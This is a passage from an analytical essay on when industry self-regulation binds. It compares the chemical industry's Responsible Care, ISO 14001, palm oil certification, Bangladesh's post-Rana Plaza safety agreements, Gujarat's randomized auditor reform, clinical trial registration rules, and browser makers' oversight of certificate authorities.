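Even so, the programme might plausibly have reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs, and that much of the improvement comes from senior managers' attention, which costs little. Workers want a safe plant too. A chief executive who has to sign a yearly report and face other chief executives at regional meetings may take safety more seriously. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so companies got little back for the money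 they spent. On this reading, the code reminded companies to do what already saved them money. The real test of whether a norm binds is whether companies follow it when compliance is expensive, and there is no good evidence that the code changed what they did in those cases.

### Outside certification after 2005

The association had tried milder checks first. From 1996, staff from other companies reviewed members' procedures but did not look for breaches of regulations. In 1992 and 1998, campaigners asked members' plants for information that the codes required them to share. Only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide it in 1998 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

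In June 2002 the association voted to require certification by independent auditors, whom the companies pay. The requirement took effect in 2005, members had until the end of 2007 to pass, and they must renew their certification every three years. In an article published by the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with a direct role in reforming the programme.

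The change let researchers test whether outside checking was what had been missing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

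There may have been less room to reduce accidents. In a 2014 paper, Li and colleagues re-estimated the programme's effect for 1995 to 2010 and no longer found the earlier reduction in accidents. Either the benefit went to early members, or the rest of the industry had caught up. That explanation doesn't work for pollution, where the programme had shown no benefit to begin with. A likelier reason is that the auditors certified management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting waste targets and reviews them every year, even if the targets are low.

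### What differed between the two industries

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Every operator, a few dozen utilities | About 130 of some 1,500 firms in 1990 |
| Shared fate | Reputation, joint insurance and shared liability | Mainly reputation |
| Inspection | Peer teams inside the plant | Self-assessment, then paid auditors from 2005 |
| Sanction | Ratings shown to other chief executives and the insurer | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
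| Regulator | Could close a plant, and did | Enforced its own laws, not the codes |

The two industries differ in five ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most, but both cases show that outside inspection was not enough by itself. Chemical companies were inspected after 2005, but this did not change their emissions, and years of inspections were not enough for Peach Bottom's managers either. King and Lenox had proposed that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, independent certifiers or the press. Certification supplied the informed outsider, but a certificate is hard to lose if the standard requires only procedures.

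Utilities depended on one another's safety more than chemical makers did, financially as well as for their reputations. Since 1975 federal law has required every reactor operator to contribute if the damage from another operator's accident exceeds that operator's insurance. There were also few enough utilities that each chief executive could know whose plant was the problem. In the chemical industry, a careless small producer could stay outside the association altogether.

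The two industries also differed in how much competition they faced. King and Lenox, citing Rees, note that government regulation reduced competition among the utilities. In the 1980s most utilities had regional monopolies, and state commissions usually let them recover approved costs from customers, so a utility could make its plant safer without losing sales to a cheaper rival. A chemical company that bought cleaner equipment could lose business to one that did not.

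Of the differences between the two programmes, the regulator's power to close a plant has the most direct evidence behind it, since Peach Bottom's managers resisted everything short of closure. But the evidence on the two programmes is uneven. Researchers could measure Responsible Care's disappointing results because most chemical firms stayed out and could be compared with members. The nuclear institute's reputation for success rests on improvement across the whole industry, which is hard to credit to the institute alone because a strict regulator was active throughout and every operator was a member.

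## Certificates and paid auditors since the 1990s

Outside certification had no measurable effect on the emissions of chemical makers in Responsible Care. But since the 1990s, private bodies have set up certification schemes for timber, flowers, food safety and much else, and there is better evidence that some of these work.

In a typical scheme, a firm hires an auditor to check whether it meets the private standard, and must pass repeat audits periodically to keep its certificate. The buyer who asks for the certificate is often another company rather than a shopper. Ford, for example, has required its suppliers to have environmental management certificates.

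If buyers don't care about the certificate, the scheme will mostly attract firms that already meet the standard. Their certificates may be accurate without having changed what any firm does.

### ISO 14001 and air pollution

The certificate that Ford asked for is ISO 14001. The International Organization for Standardization, a Geneva body that links national standards institutes, launched it in 1996. To earn it, a plant must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities, and have a way of correcting problems. The standard does not limit pollution. A plant must show that it has a management system in place and is committed to obeying environmental law better than before, but it doesn't have to show that it has done so. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 a plant.

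The certificate, like Responsible Care's codes, covered procedures rather than results. Yet Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certified plants spent less time in breach of air pollution law. They studied 3,709 American plants, 151 of them certified by December 2001, and counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as out of compliance. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a gap of about four days a year. The gap grew to about 25 days once Potoski and Prakash adjusted for the plants' earlier records, size, industry and inspections, and for how likely each plant was to seek a certificate.

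Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the adjustment. Its direction is plausible, because plants that had always obeyed or always broken the law were the least likely to seek a certificate, and the typical applicant had a mixed record and room to improve.

The size of the effect is less certain. Potoski and Prakash corrected for selection much as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did for Responsible Care, using a variable that should affect only whether a plant joined. They chose each plant's air pollution emissions in the mid-1990s, arguing that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping rather than limit quantities. But a plant that emits more may also have more equipment that can break down. They report that the result does not depend on this choice, although without it the correction relies on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the other factors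 behind plants' decisions. The raw figures also contain an error, since the paper gives 11.4 per cent as the average for all 3,709 plants, which is impossible if the uncertified ones, 96 per cent of the total, averaged 12.5.

Even if 25 days is right, the certificate was helping plants comply with rules that the state already enforced. Plants were more likely to seek one if inspectors visited them more often or if their state had stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. Only one of the three managers of certified plants whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought that the certificate meant anything to consumers, but all nine environmental regulators they spoke to took it as a sign of some commitment. Regulators may have been the most important audience, and Potoski and Prakash did not claim that ISO 14001 would work if the law were weaker. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*,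 they report that certified plants also pollute less on average, and that the value of the certificate's reputation depends on the policy and economic setting.

Regulators also mattered to whether American plants kept their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

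The ISO 14001 study is only weak evidence against this, even though its estimated effect was slightly larger once plants with imperfect records were included. Plants that were always in breach seldom sought a certificate, so the study provides little evidence about what certification would do for the worst offenders.

### Certified palm oil

An ISO 14001 auditor checks how a plant is managed, whereas the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, the crop's main certification scheme, restricts what growers do to their land. Carlson's slides, *Does RSPO Certification Reduce Deforestation or Fire in Indonesia?*, list the main rules. Growers must not have cleared primary forest after 2005, and they must not use fire to clear land. They must also protect areas of high conservation value and strips of land beside rivers. About a fifth of the world's palm oil was certified in 2017.

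Researchers can use satellite images to check for deforestation instead of relying on auditors. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, compared certified and uncertified plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. According to UC Santa Barbara, they estimated that certification reduced deforestation by about 30 per cent compared with similar uncertified plantations. Growers who leave forest standing give up income they could earn from the land, so the scheme did bind some members.

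However, Carlson and colleagues found that growers mainly certified older plantations that had already lost most of their forest. The plantations with the most forest left to clear were mostly outside the scheme and not bound by its rules, which limits what a 30 per cent reduction can achieve.

Certification had no detectable effect on fires, even though the standard forbade growers to start them. Some fires may have spread from neighbouring land, or auditors who visit occasionally may not find out who lit them. Certification also did not reduce the clearing of peat swamp forest, which holds a great deal of carbon. Carlson and colleagues recommended banning all planting on peat and routinely monitoring forest loss on all land that members hold, certified or not.

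Many companies had used the certificate to back up their promises to buy only "sustainable" palm oil. Mongabay's *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017) quotes Carlson as saying that the findings were no reason to abandon the scheme, but that its standard was not sufficient for a company that had promised zero deforestation.

### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

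Factories and plantations can choose whether to apply for a certificate. In Bangladesh, foreign clothing companies made safety inspections a condition of doing business with them.

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Many large foreign buyers had already been monitoring their Bangladeshi suppliers through their own programmes. Under heavy pressure at home, they then began to act jointly, in two separate groups.

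European companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with labour unions. A union could take a company to binding arbitration if it thought the company was breaking the agreement. Several American retailers refused to sign, which Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, attributes to the unions' involvement and the arbitration clause. These retailers instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Target, Costco and Gap.

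Factories faced much the same threat from both groups, since a factory that would not make repairs could lose its customers. The agreements differed in how they held buyers to their promises. An Accord member that kept ordering from a dangerous factory because it offered the lowest price risked an arbitration award, which courts in most countries would enforce, while an Alliance member that did so mainly risked criticism.

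In 2016 two international union federations used the Accord's clause to accuse two companies of failing to make their suppliers repair buildings on time. Both companies settled, one of them for $2.3 million. Unions had no such claim against the Alliance's members, because the unions were not parties to its agreement. Two cases are too few to tell how the Accord's other members behaved, but they show that the clause could cost a company money, so the Accord was partly backed by the possibility of state enforcement.

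The Alliance still had a strong hold over its 600 to 700 suppliers, which employed 1.21 million people. It required them to undergo building inspections, repairs and safety training, and a factory that fell short could lose the orders of all 29 members at once. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years, whereas Responsible Care had led to no expulsions by 2000. Each suspension also hurt the members, because they lost a supplier.

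Even so, repairs took a long time. Boudreau followed 80 of the Alliance's suppliers. When she first visited them, mostly in 2017, only a quarter had finished at least 90 per cent of the repairs the Alliance required. Many of the remaining repairs needed large investments.

It is hard to tell how much safer these agreements made the industry. The Accord and the Alliance together oversaw 60 to 70 per cent of the garment sector, and the government oversaw the rest with help from the International Labour Organization. The government-supervised factories sold to different customers, so they make a poor comparison group. Western governments also withdrew trade benefits from Bangladesh after the disasters, which put pressure on the state and the whole industry at the same time.

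The Alliance closed on 31 December 2018, as its members had agreed at the start. Twenty-two of the 29 members joined a successor, Nirapon, and the other seven broke no promise by leaving. Nirapon was still operating in mid-2023.

### A randomized trial of safety committees

Bangladesh amended its labour law in July 2013 to require a safety committee in every factory with 50 or more workers. Managers and workers hold equal numbers of seats, and the committee must meet and look for hazards at least once a quarter. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

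The Alliance decided to enforce the law on its own suppliers. Private companies therefore enforced a rule the state had written, the reverse of an ordinary contract, in which the state enforces terms that private parties write.

The Alliance introduced its programme in stages, so Boudreau could randomly assign 41 factories to start first and 43 to wait. The Alliance gave four committee members at each factory in the first group two days of training. Each committee then wrote an action plan, and for six months the factory had to send proof of every step within two or three days. The Alliance told factories that repeated failure could lead towards suspension. Boudreau's team visited all the factories before the programme and about five and ten months later to interview workers, check documents and inspect the production floor. The Alliance helped to pay for the research but had no right to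 review or block it.

After five months, 56 per cent of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Boudreau combined many such items into an index of compliance with the law, which rose by 0.22 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely factories differ on each item. Her index of safety conditions rose by about 0.16. Workers were somewhat more likely to wear protective equipment and use machines with proper guards. In the 62 factories with usable records, about 15 per cent fewer workers visited the medical clinic, though this result has borderline statistical significance.

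Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant and came from minor injuries. An active committee may encourage workers to report cuts and bruises they would once have ignored, so recorded injuries are a poor measure of safety. Boudreau had expected this problem and relied mainly on her team's own observations.

Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably change, so compliance seems to have cost the factories little. The trial is therefore a limited test of whether the norm binds. Stronger committees did not speed up the expensive building repairs.

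The gains also depended on how well a factory was run. Boudreau divided the factories by how often managers met workers to discuss production. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the half that met more often and by only 0.08 in the other half, where safety barely improved and workers' job satisfaction fell. By the last visit, after the intensive checks had stopped, the compliance gain remained, but the safety gain had halved to about 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant.

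The threat of lost business probably matters as much as the checking. Boudreau cites Matthew Amengual and Greg Distelhorst's study of Gap's suppliers, which found that a failing audit grade led to improvement when it came with the threat of fewer orders.

The trial also exposed errors in the Alliance's records. By the second visit, 36 factories had taken part in the programme. Boudreau's team found that the committees at 13 of them had never done a risk assessment, although the Alliance's files recorded that all 13 had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

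### Who pays the auditor

The Alliance was wrong about a third of those factories even though the buyers, not the factories, funded it. Most auditors are paid by the firms they inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of this arrangement at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, most of them textile factories.

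The state had made these audits compulsory. Government inspections were failing, so in 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

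Audit prices were suspiciously low. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000, a price at which an auditor could hardly have taken all the samples.

In 2009 Duflo and colleagues, working with the regulator, randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system for two years.

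| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By lot |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks of readings | None | One in five, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher fees for accurate auditors in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

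Engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end, they also re-checked some plants that were under the usual system, without warning the auditors, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but re-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checked readings. Auditors seem to have recorded readings that would pass without attracting attention.

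The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they were paid centrally and subject to re-checks, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

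Despite this, the share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57 to about 60 per cent, which is not a significant change. A rough calculation shows how both results can be true. One standard measure of water pollution is the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down the waste. Among plants that did not send their waste water elsewhere for treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams a litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would bring the average to about 148, still almost five times the limit.

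The dirtiest plants were the ones that cut their pollution, because the regulator's harshest penalties fell mainly on heavy polluters. When inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the resulting actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power or water. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, the figure was below 10 per cent. Honest reports therefore exposed heavy polluters to severe penalties, while plants slightly over the limit still faced little punishment.

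### Designing an audit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If their work is re-checked but the plant still picks the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in customers. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is too low, they cannot afford to take the measurements. Reported pollution fell through the first year and jumped at the start of the second, when accuracy began to affect pay, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect.

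The reform was also fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $1,300 a plant, including what plants spent on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300 a plant, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They warn that the gains might fade after two years if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. They also say some audits would need a different design. Accountants, for instance, might need assignments of several years because they take time to learn a client's books.

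Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited firm did not hire its own auditor. Auditors who care about their reputation might still stay honest, and the researchers found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge higher prices. But concern for reputation was evidently not enough to keep most reports truthful.

A private certification scheme could copy much of this without the state. It could collect a fee from every applicant, assign auditors at random and pay other auditors to repeat some of the visits. But applicants might move to a rival scheme that let them choose their auditors, unless buyers insisted on the stricter one. Someone must also act on bad reports. In Gujarat this was the regulator, which had cut off power or water to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. In a private scheme, buyers would have to act instead, as the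 Alliance's members did when they stopped ordering from suspended factories.

India's environment ministry has since adopted random assignment in national rules issued on 29 August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a government-appointed agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who holds authority. The audits will supplement the regulators' own monitoring. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the audits' success will depend partly on whether regulators have the money to enforce the law and do so credibly.

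## Medical journals and web browsers as gatekeepers since 2005

In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because a regulator could shut down the worst plants. Medical journals and browser makers have no such power, but both control access to something that people in their field need. Since 2005 both have used that control to change common practice, and the journals did so within a few months.

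### The editors' deadline

A company that runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the four favourable ones can make a useless drug look good, because readers don't know about the other six. Trial registration makes this harder. Before the first patient enrols, the researchers file a public entry that names the treatment and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that will decide whether the treatment works. If they never publish the trial, the entry remains public without any results. If they switch to a more flattering measurement, anyone can find the change by comparing the article with the entry.

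The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 under a law that covered only some trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. The editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and several other journals went further in a joint statement of September 2004, *Clinical trial registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004). They would consider a trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Researchers with trials already under way had until 13 September to register them. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed twenty items that an entry had to contain, including the primary outcome and when the researchers would measure it.

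ClinicalTrials.gov grew from 13,153 registered studies on 20 May 2005 to 22,714 on 11 October (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*). Most of the new entries were treatment trials.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

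The existing law explains little of this increase. It required companies to register only trials run under a particular kind of FDA application, and 45 per cent of the company trials added in those months had no such application, compared with 4 per cent of the company trials already on the registry in May. Universities and foundations had hardly used the registry before, and more than half of the trials they added took place outside the United States. Scandals over hidden safety data, such as the one about the painkiller Vioxx, had put pressure on companies, and Congress was considering a stricter law. But registrations surged in the weeks around 13 September, a deadline that only the editors had set.

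Registering a trial takes little effort, so the surge in registrations is only limited evidence that the norm binds. Companies were less willing to give details. In May, 91 per cent of Merck's drug trials had a vague phrase such as "investigational drug" in place of the drug's name. The editors complained publicly that month, and by October Merck had corrected nearly all of its entries, but Zarin and colleagues still found vague names in 21 per cent of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11 per cent of Pfizer's. The editors required companies to state the primary outcome, but the registry made it optional for them, and they left it blank in 24 per cent of the trials they added. Novartis filled it in for 8 of 239 trials.

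### Late entries and changed outcomes

Registration helps prevent selective reporting mainly if it happens in advance. A late entry shows that a trial exists, but the researchers may have chosen the listed outcome after seeing the data. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, combined 40 studies covering 8,773 published trials and estimated that 53 per cent were registered, but only 20 per cent of all trials were registered in advance.

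These averages make the editors' rule look weaker than it was, because they include trials that began before 2005 and journals that never adopted the rule. Among trials that began recruiting after 2005, about 65 per cent were on a registry. Practice has since improved. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, cite a study of rheumatology trials that found 59 per cent were registered in advance, and a study of Swiss trials that found 69 per cent were.

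Blanco and colleagues also followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without the proper advance registration that the rule required. Most had been registered late, typically about six months after the first patient enrolled. *The BMJ* accepted one, whose authors explained that their first attempt to register had failed because of a wrong email address. Other journals published 154 more. In all, 96 of the 176 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule, usually within about a year of the original submission. Only 24 of the published articles disclosed the problem.

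The sample includes only trials that broke the rule, so it does not show how many researchers followed the rule. It does show that rejection by a strict journal rarely prevented publication. The editors' committee has no way of checking whether journals follow its recommendations. In April 2025 it stopped publishing a list of journals that claimed to follow them, because of concerns about the list's accuracy.

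Even when researchers register a trial on time, the published article often reports a different primary outcome. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 389 trials whose researchers had clearly stated a primary outcome in advance, and found that 130 (a third) had changed at least one. In about half of those, the article left out the registered outcome or did not identify it as primary. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major difference in 27 per cent of the more recent trials it examined in gastroenterology and liver disease.

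*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, estimated that between 29 and 37 per cent of studies had changed their primary outcome. Some of these changes are harmless, since a researcher may have a good reason to alter a plan and may disclose the change in the article. Most of the 89 articles did not record whether researchers had done so.

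An editor could find most such changes by comparing the two documents, but few people have tried to get them corrected. In one project, researchers checked every trial that five journals published over six weeks and sent the editors 58 letters about discrepancies. In a later experiment, giving peer reviewers information about each study's registration had no detectable effect. The rule was therefore strongest where it was easy to follow. Registering a trial takes some paperwork, while reporting the original outcome can mean publishing a disappointing result.

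### What the later American law added

In 2007 Congress passed a law, known as FDAAA, that required sponsors to register many trials of drugs and medical devices within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They also had to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. The law came too late to cause the 2005 surge in registrations. It probably did much more than the editors to get results posted, since the editors had not asked for results on the registry. The causes of the growth in registrations after 2007 are harder to separate. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law does not cover most of them. Journals, funders and ethics committees may all have encouraged the rest.

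The clearest change came among companies seeking approval for a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the law did not cover with later trials that it did. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and all 41 of the later ones. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were never published in a journal and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. Only six of the later trials lacked a positive result, and all six were published, one of them misleadingly. The numbers are small, and these companies had a strong reason to please the regulator that would decide on their drug.

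Compliance was much lower across all the trials that the law covers. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of the trials and at all for 64 per cent. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31 per cent.

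The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day. The Center Square reported in April 2026 that the agency had sent 232 warning letters since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 but had imposed no fines. That spring the FDA (2026) estimated that 30 per cent of the trials that the law very probably covers still had no results on the registry, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In October it issued two more notices, both to biotech companies over missing trial data (Russo, 2026).

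Trial reporting can be much worse where no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in 2020 that leading British universities had posted no results on that registry for about 90 per cent of their finished trials. The American law covered almost none of these trials. Many of the results may have appeared in journals, and British universities differ from American drug companies in other ways. Still, the contrast suggests that a legal duty raises reporting even when the state hardly enforces it.

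### How a browser decides whom to trust

The browser makers' rule is much harder to evade. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that it has reached the bank. A certificate authority supplies this evidence by checking that whoever requests a certificate controls the web address, then signing the certificate, a small file that links the address to the site's encryption key. The browser checks the signature against a built-in list of authorities. If the authority is not listed, the browser shows a full-page warning, and most visitors leave. An authority that loses its place therefore has almost nothing to sell to public websites.

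Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, maintain the most important lists. They have to be careful about which authorities they admit, because any authority on a list can generally issue a certificate for any address. A badly run authority in one country can therefore endanger a bank's customers in another.

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, which adopted its Baseline Requirements in 2011. A change needs votes from two-thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers. In practice, browser makers can impose a rule that the authorities have rejected. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. A few months later Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days, and authorities had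 to comply if they wanted their customers' sites to work on iPhones. When Apple proposed in 2025 to reduce the limit in stages to 47 days, no authority voted against it.

### From DigiNotar to Entrust

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's addresses. Somebody used that certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, and investigators later counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. The breach became public at the end of August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities Google used. The main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days. The Dutch government, whose own websites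 relied on DigiNotar's certificates, took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt that September.

Symantec was far larger than DigiNotar. It was one of the largest certificate authorities in the world, and Google put its share at more than 30 per cent of valid certificates in 2015. That year Google found that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, as part of a test. In January 2017 an independent researcher found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies that checked applicants on its behalf, and questioned at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and said the problem affected 127 certificates.

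Google's Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's old certificates in two stages, in April and October 2018, because rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. Mozilla postponed its own final step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites had still not replaced theirs. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the buyer.

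Browsers also acted against Entrust, a long-established North American authority, in a case that involved no intruder or false identity. In March 2024 it emerged that Entrust had issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link. The rules gave it five days to cancel them, but Entrust at first resisted. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing a pattern of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so websites had time to move. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in early 2025. From August 2025 Chrome likewise rejected new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

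The browser makers thus moved from punishing disasters to punishing poor compliance.

### Public logs and faulty certificates

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed for weeks because nobody outside the company could see what it had issued. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp. The log ties each new entry mathematically to all earlier ones, so others can detect a deleted or altered entry by comparing copies. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these timestamps. A bank can therefore watch the logs for certificates it did not request, and outsiders can search millions of certificates for mistakes. Both the 2015 and the 2017 discoveries about Symantec came from the logs.

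Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, measured such mistakes with a program that tests certificates against the common rules. The error rate had fallen sharply since 2012, and in 2017 only 0.02 per cent of certificates contained an error. The average was low largely because a few large authorities issued nearly all their certificates correctly, while many small authorities still made frequent errors. One of the large authorities, the non-profit Let's Encrypt, began issuing free, automated certificates in late 2015, so part of the fall came from a change in who issued certificates rather than from better work by the older authorities.

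The program also misses the most dangerous failures. It can detect a missing field or a certificate that lasts too long, but DigiNotar's false certificate for Google could have been correctly formatted. But Kumar and colleagues found that authorities with many formatting errors tended to have other management problems, which supports browser makers treating small errors as a warning. Since March 2025 the common rules have required authorities to run such checks before they sign a certificate.

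Cancelling faulty certificates on time is much more disruptive than formatting them correctly, because it can take customers' websites offline. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a fault in its checks that affected about three million certificates. It cancelled 1.7 million by the deadline and left most of the others in place, judging that cancelling them would harm users more than the fault would. No browser maker removed Let's Encrypt from its list of trusted issuers.

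DigiCert behaved differently in July 2024, a month after Google's announcement about Entrust. It found that it had omitted an underscore from one of its checks on about 83,000 certificates, and told customers it would cancel them within 24 hours, as the industry's private rules required. One customer obtained a temporary order from a federal court in Utah to stop it, and DigiCert then gave customers with critical systems a few more days. This is a single case, but it is good evidence that the norm was binding without state enforcement, since DigiCert was prepared to anger thousands of customers over a technical fault and the only court involved delayed compliance.

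### Who checks the browser makers?

Critics object that a handful of companies can close a business without a trial or an appeal. Google makes the most widely used browser and runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors. Browser makers can also remove an authority that has not issued a bad certificate. In 2022 Mozilla and Microsoft dropped TrustCor, a small authority registered in Panama, largely because of its ties to a company that had distributed spyware, although nobody had shown that TrustCor misused its certificates.

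Defenders reply that the process is unusually open. The rules are public, and authorities have to explain their failures in reports that anyone can read and question. Mozilla debates removals on a public mailing list, and the evidence often comes from logs that outsiders can check. Google also had little to gain from removing Entrust, since many other authorities were competing for Entrust's customers. Mozilla and Apple reached the same conclusion as Google.

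This seems a good answer to the charge that the decisions are arbitrary. It is less convincing on appeals, because an authority that Chrome rejects has no other body to appeal to, whatever Mozilla decides. Governments have begun to set their own limits. A 2024 European Union regulation requires browsers to recognise a class of certificates from authorities that member states supervise, but lets browser makers take precautions against an authority when they have well-founded security concerns. Many security researchers opposed the rule because it could force browsers to trust an authority they would otherwise have removed.

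### What an effective gatekeeper needs

Journals and browser makers changed practice quickly because breaches left public evidence, they controlled something practitioners badly needed, and they lost little by refusing an applicant. Journals met these conditions less fully, which largely explains their weaker record.

Anyone can compare a trial's registration date with the date its first patient enrolled, but the check isn't automatic, and many editors don't do it. Chrome automatically checks each new certificate for log timestamps, and independent researchers search the logs for subtler faults.

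Researchers need to publish, but one whom *The BMJ* turns away can try dozens of other journals. A certificate authority that Chrome rejects has no such alternative, because its customers need visitors who use Chrome. The Production Code's seal had similar force to Chrome's approval while the studios owned the main theatres, but lost it when films could reach audiences without a seal.

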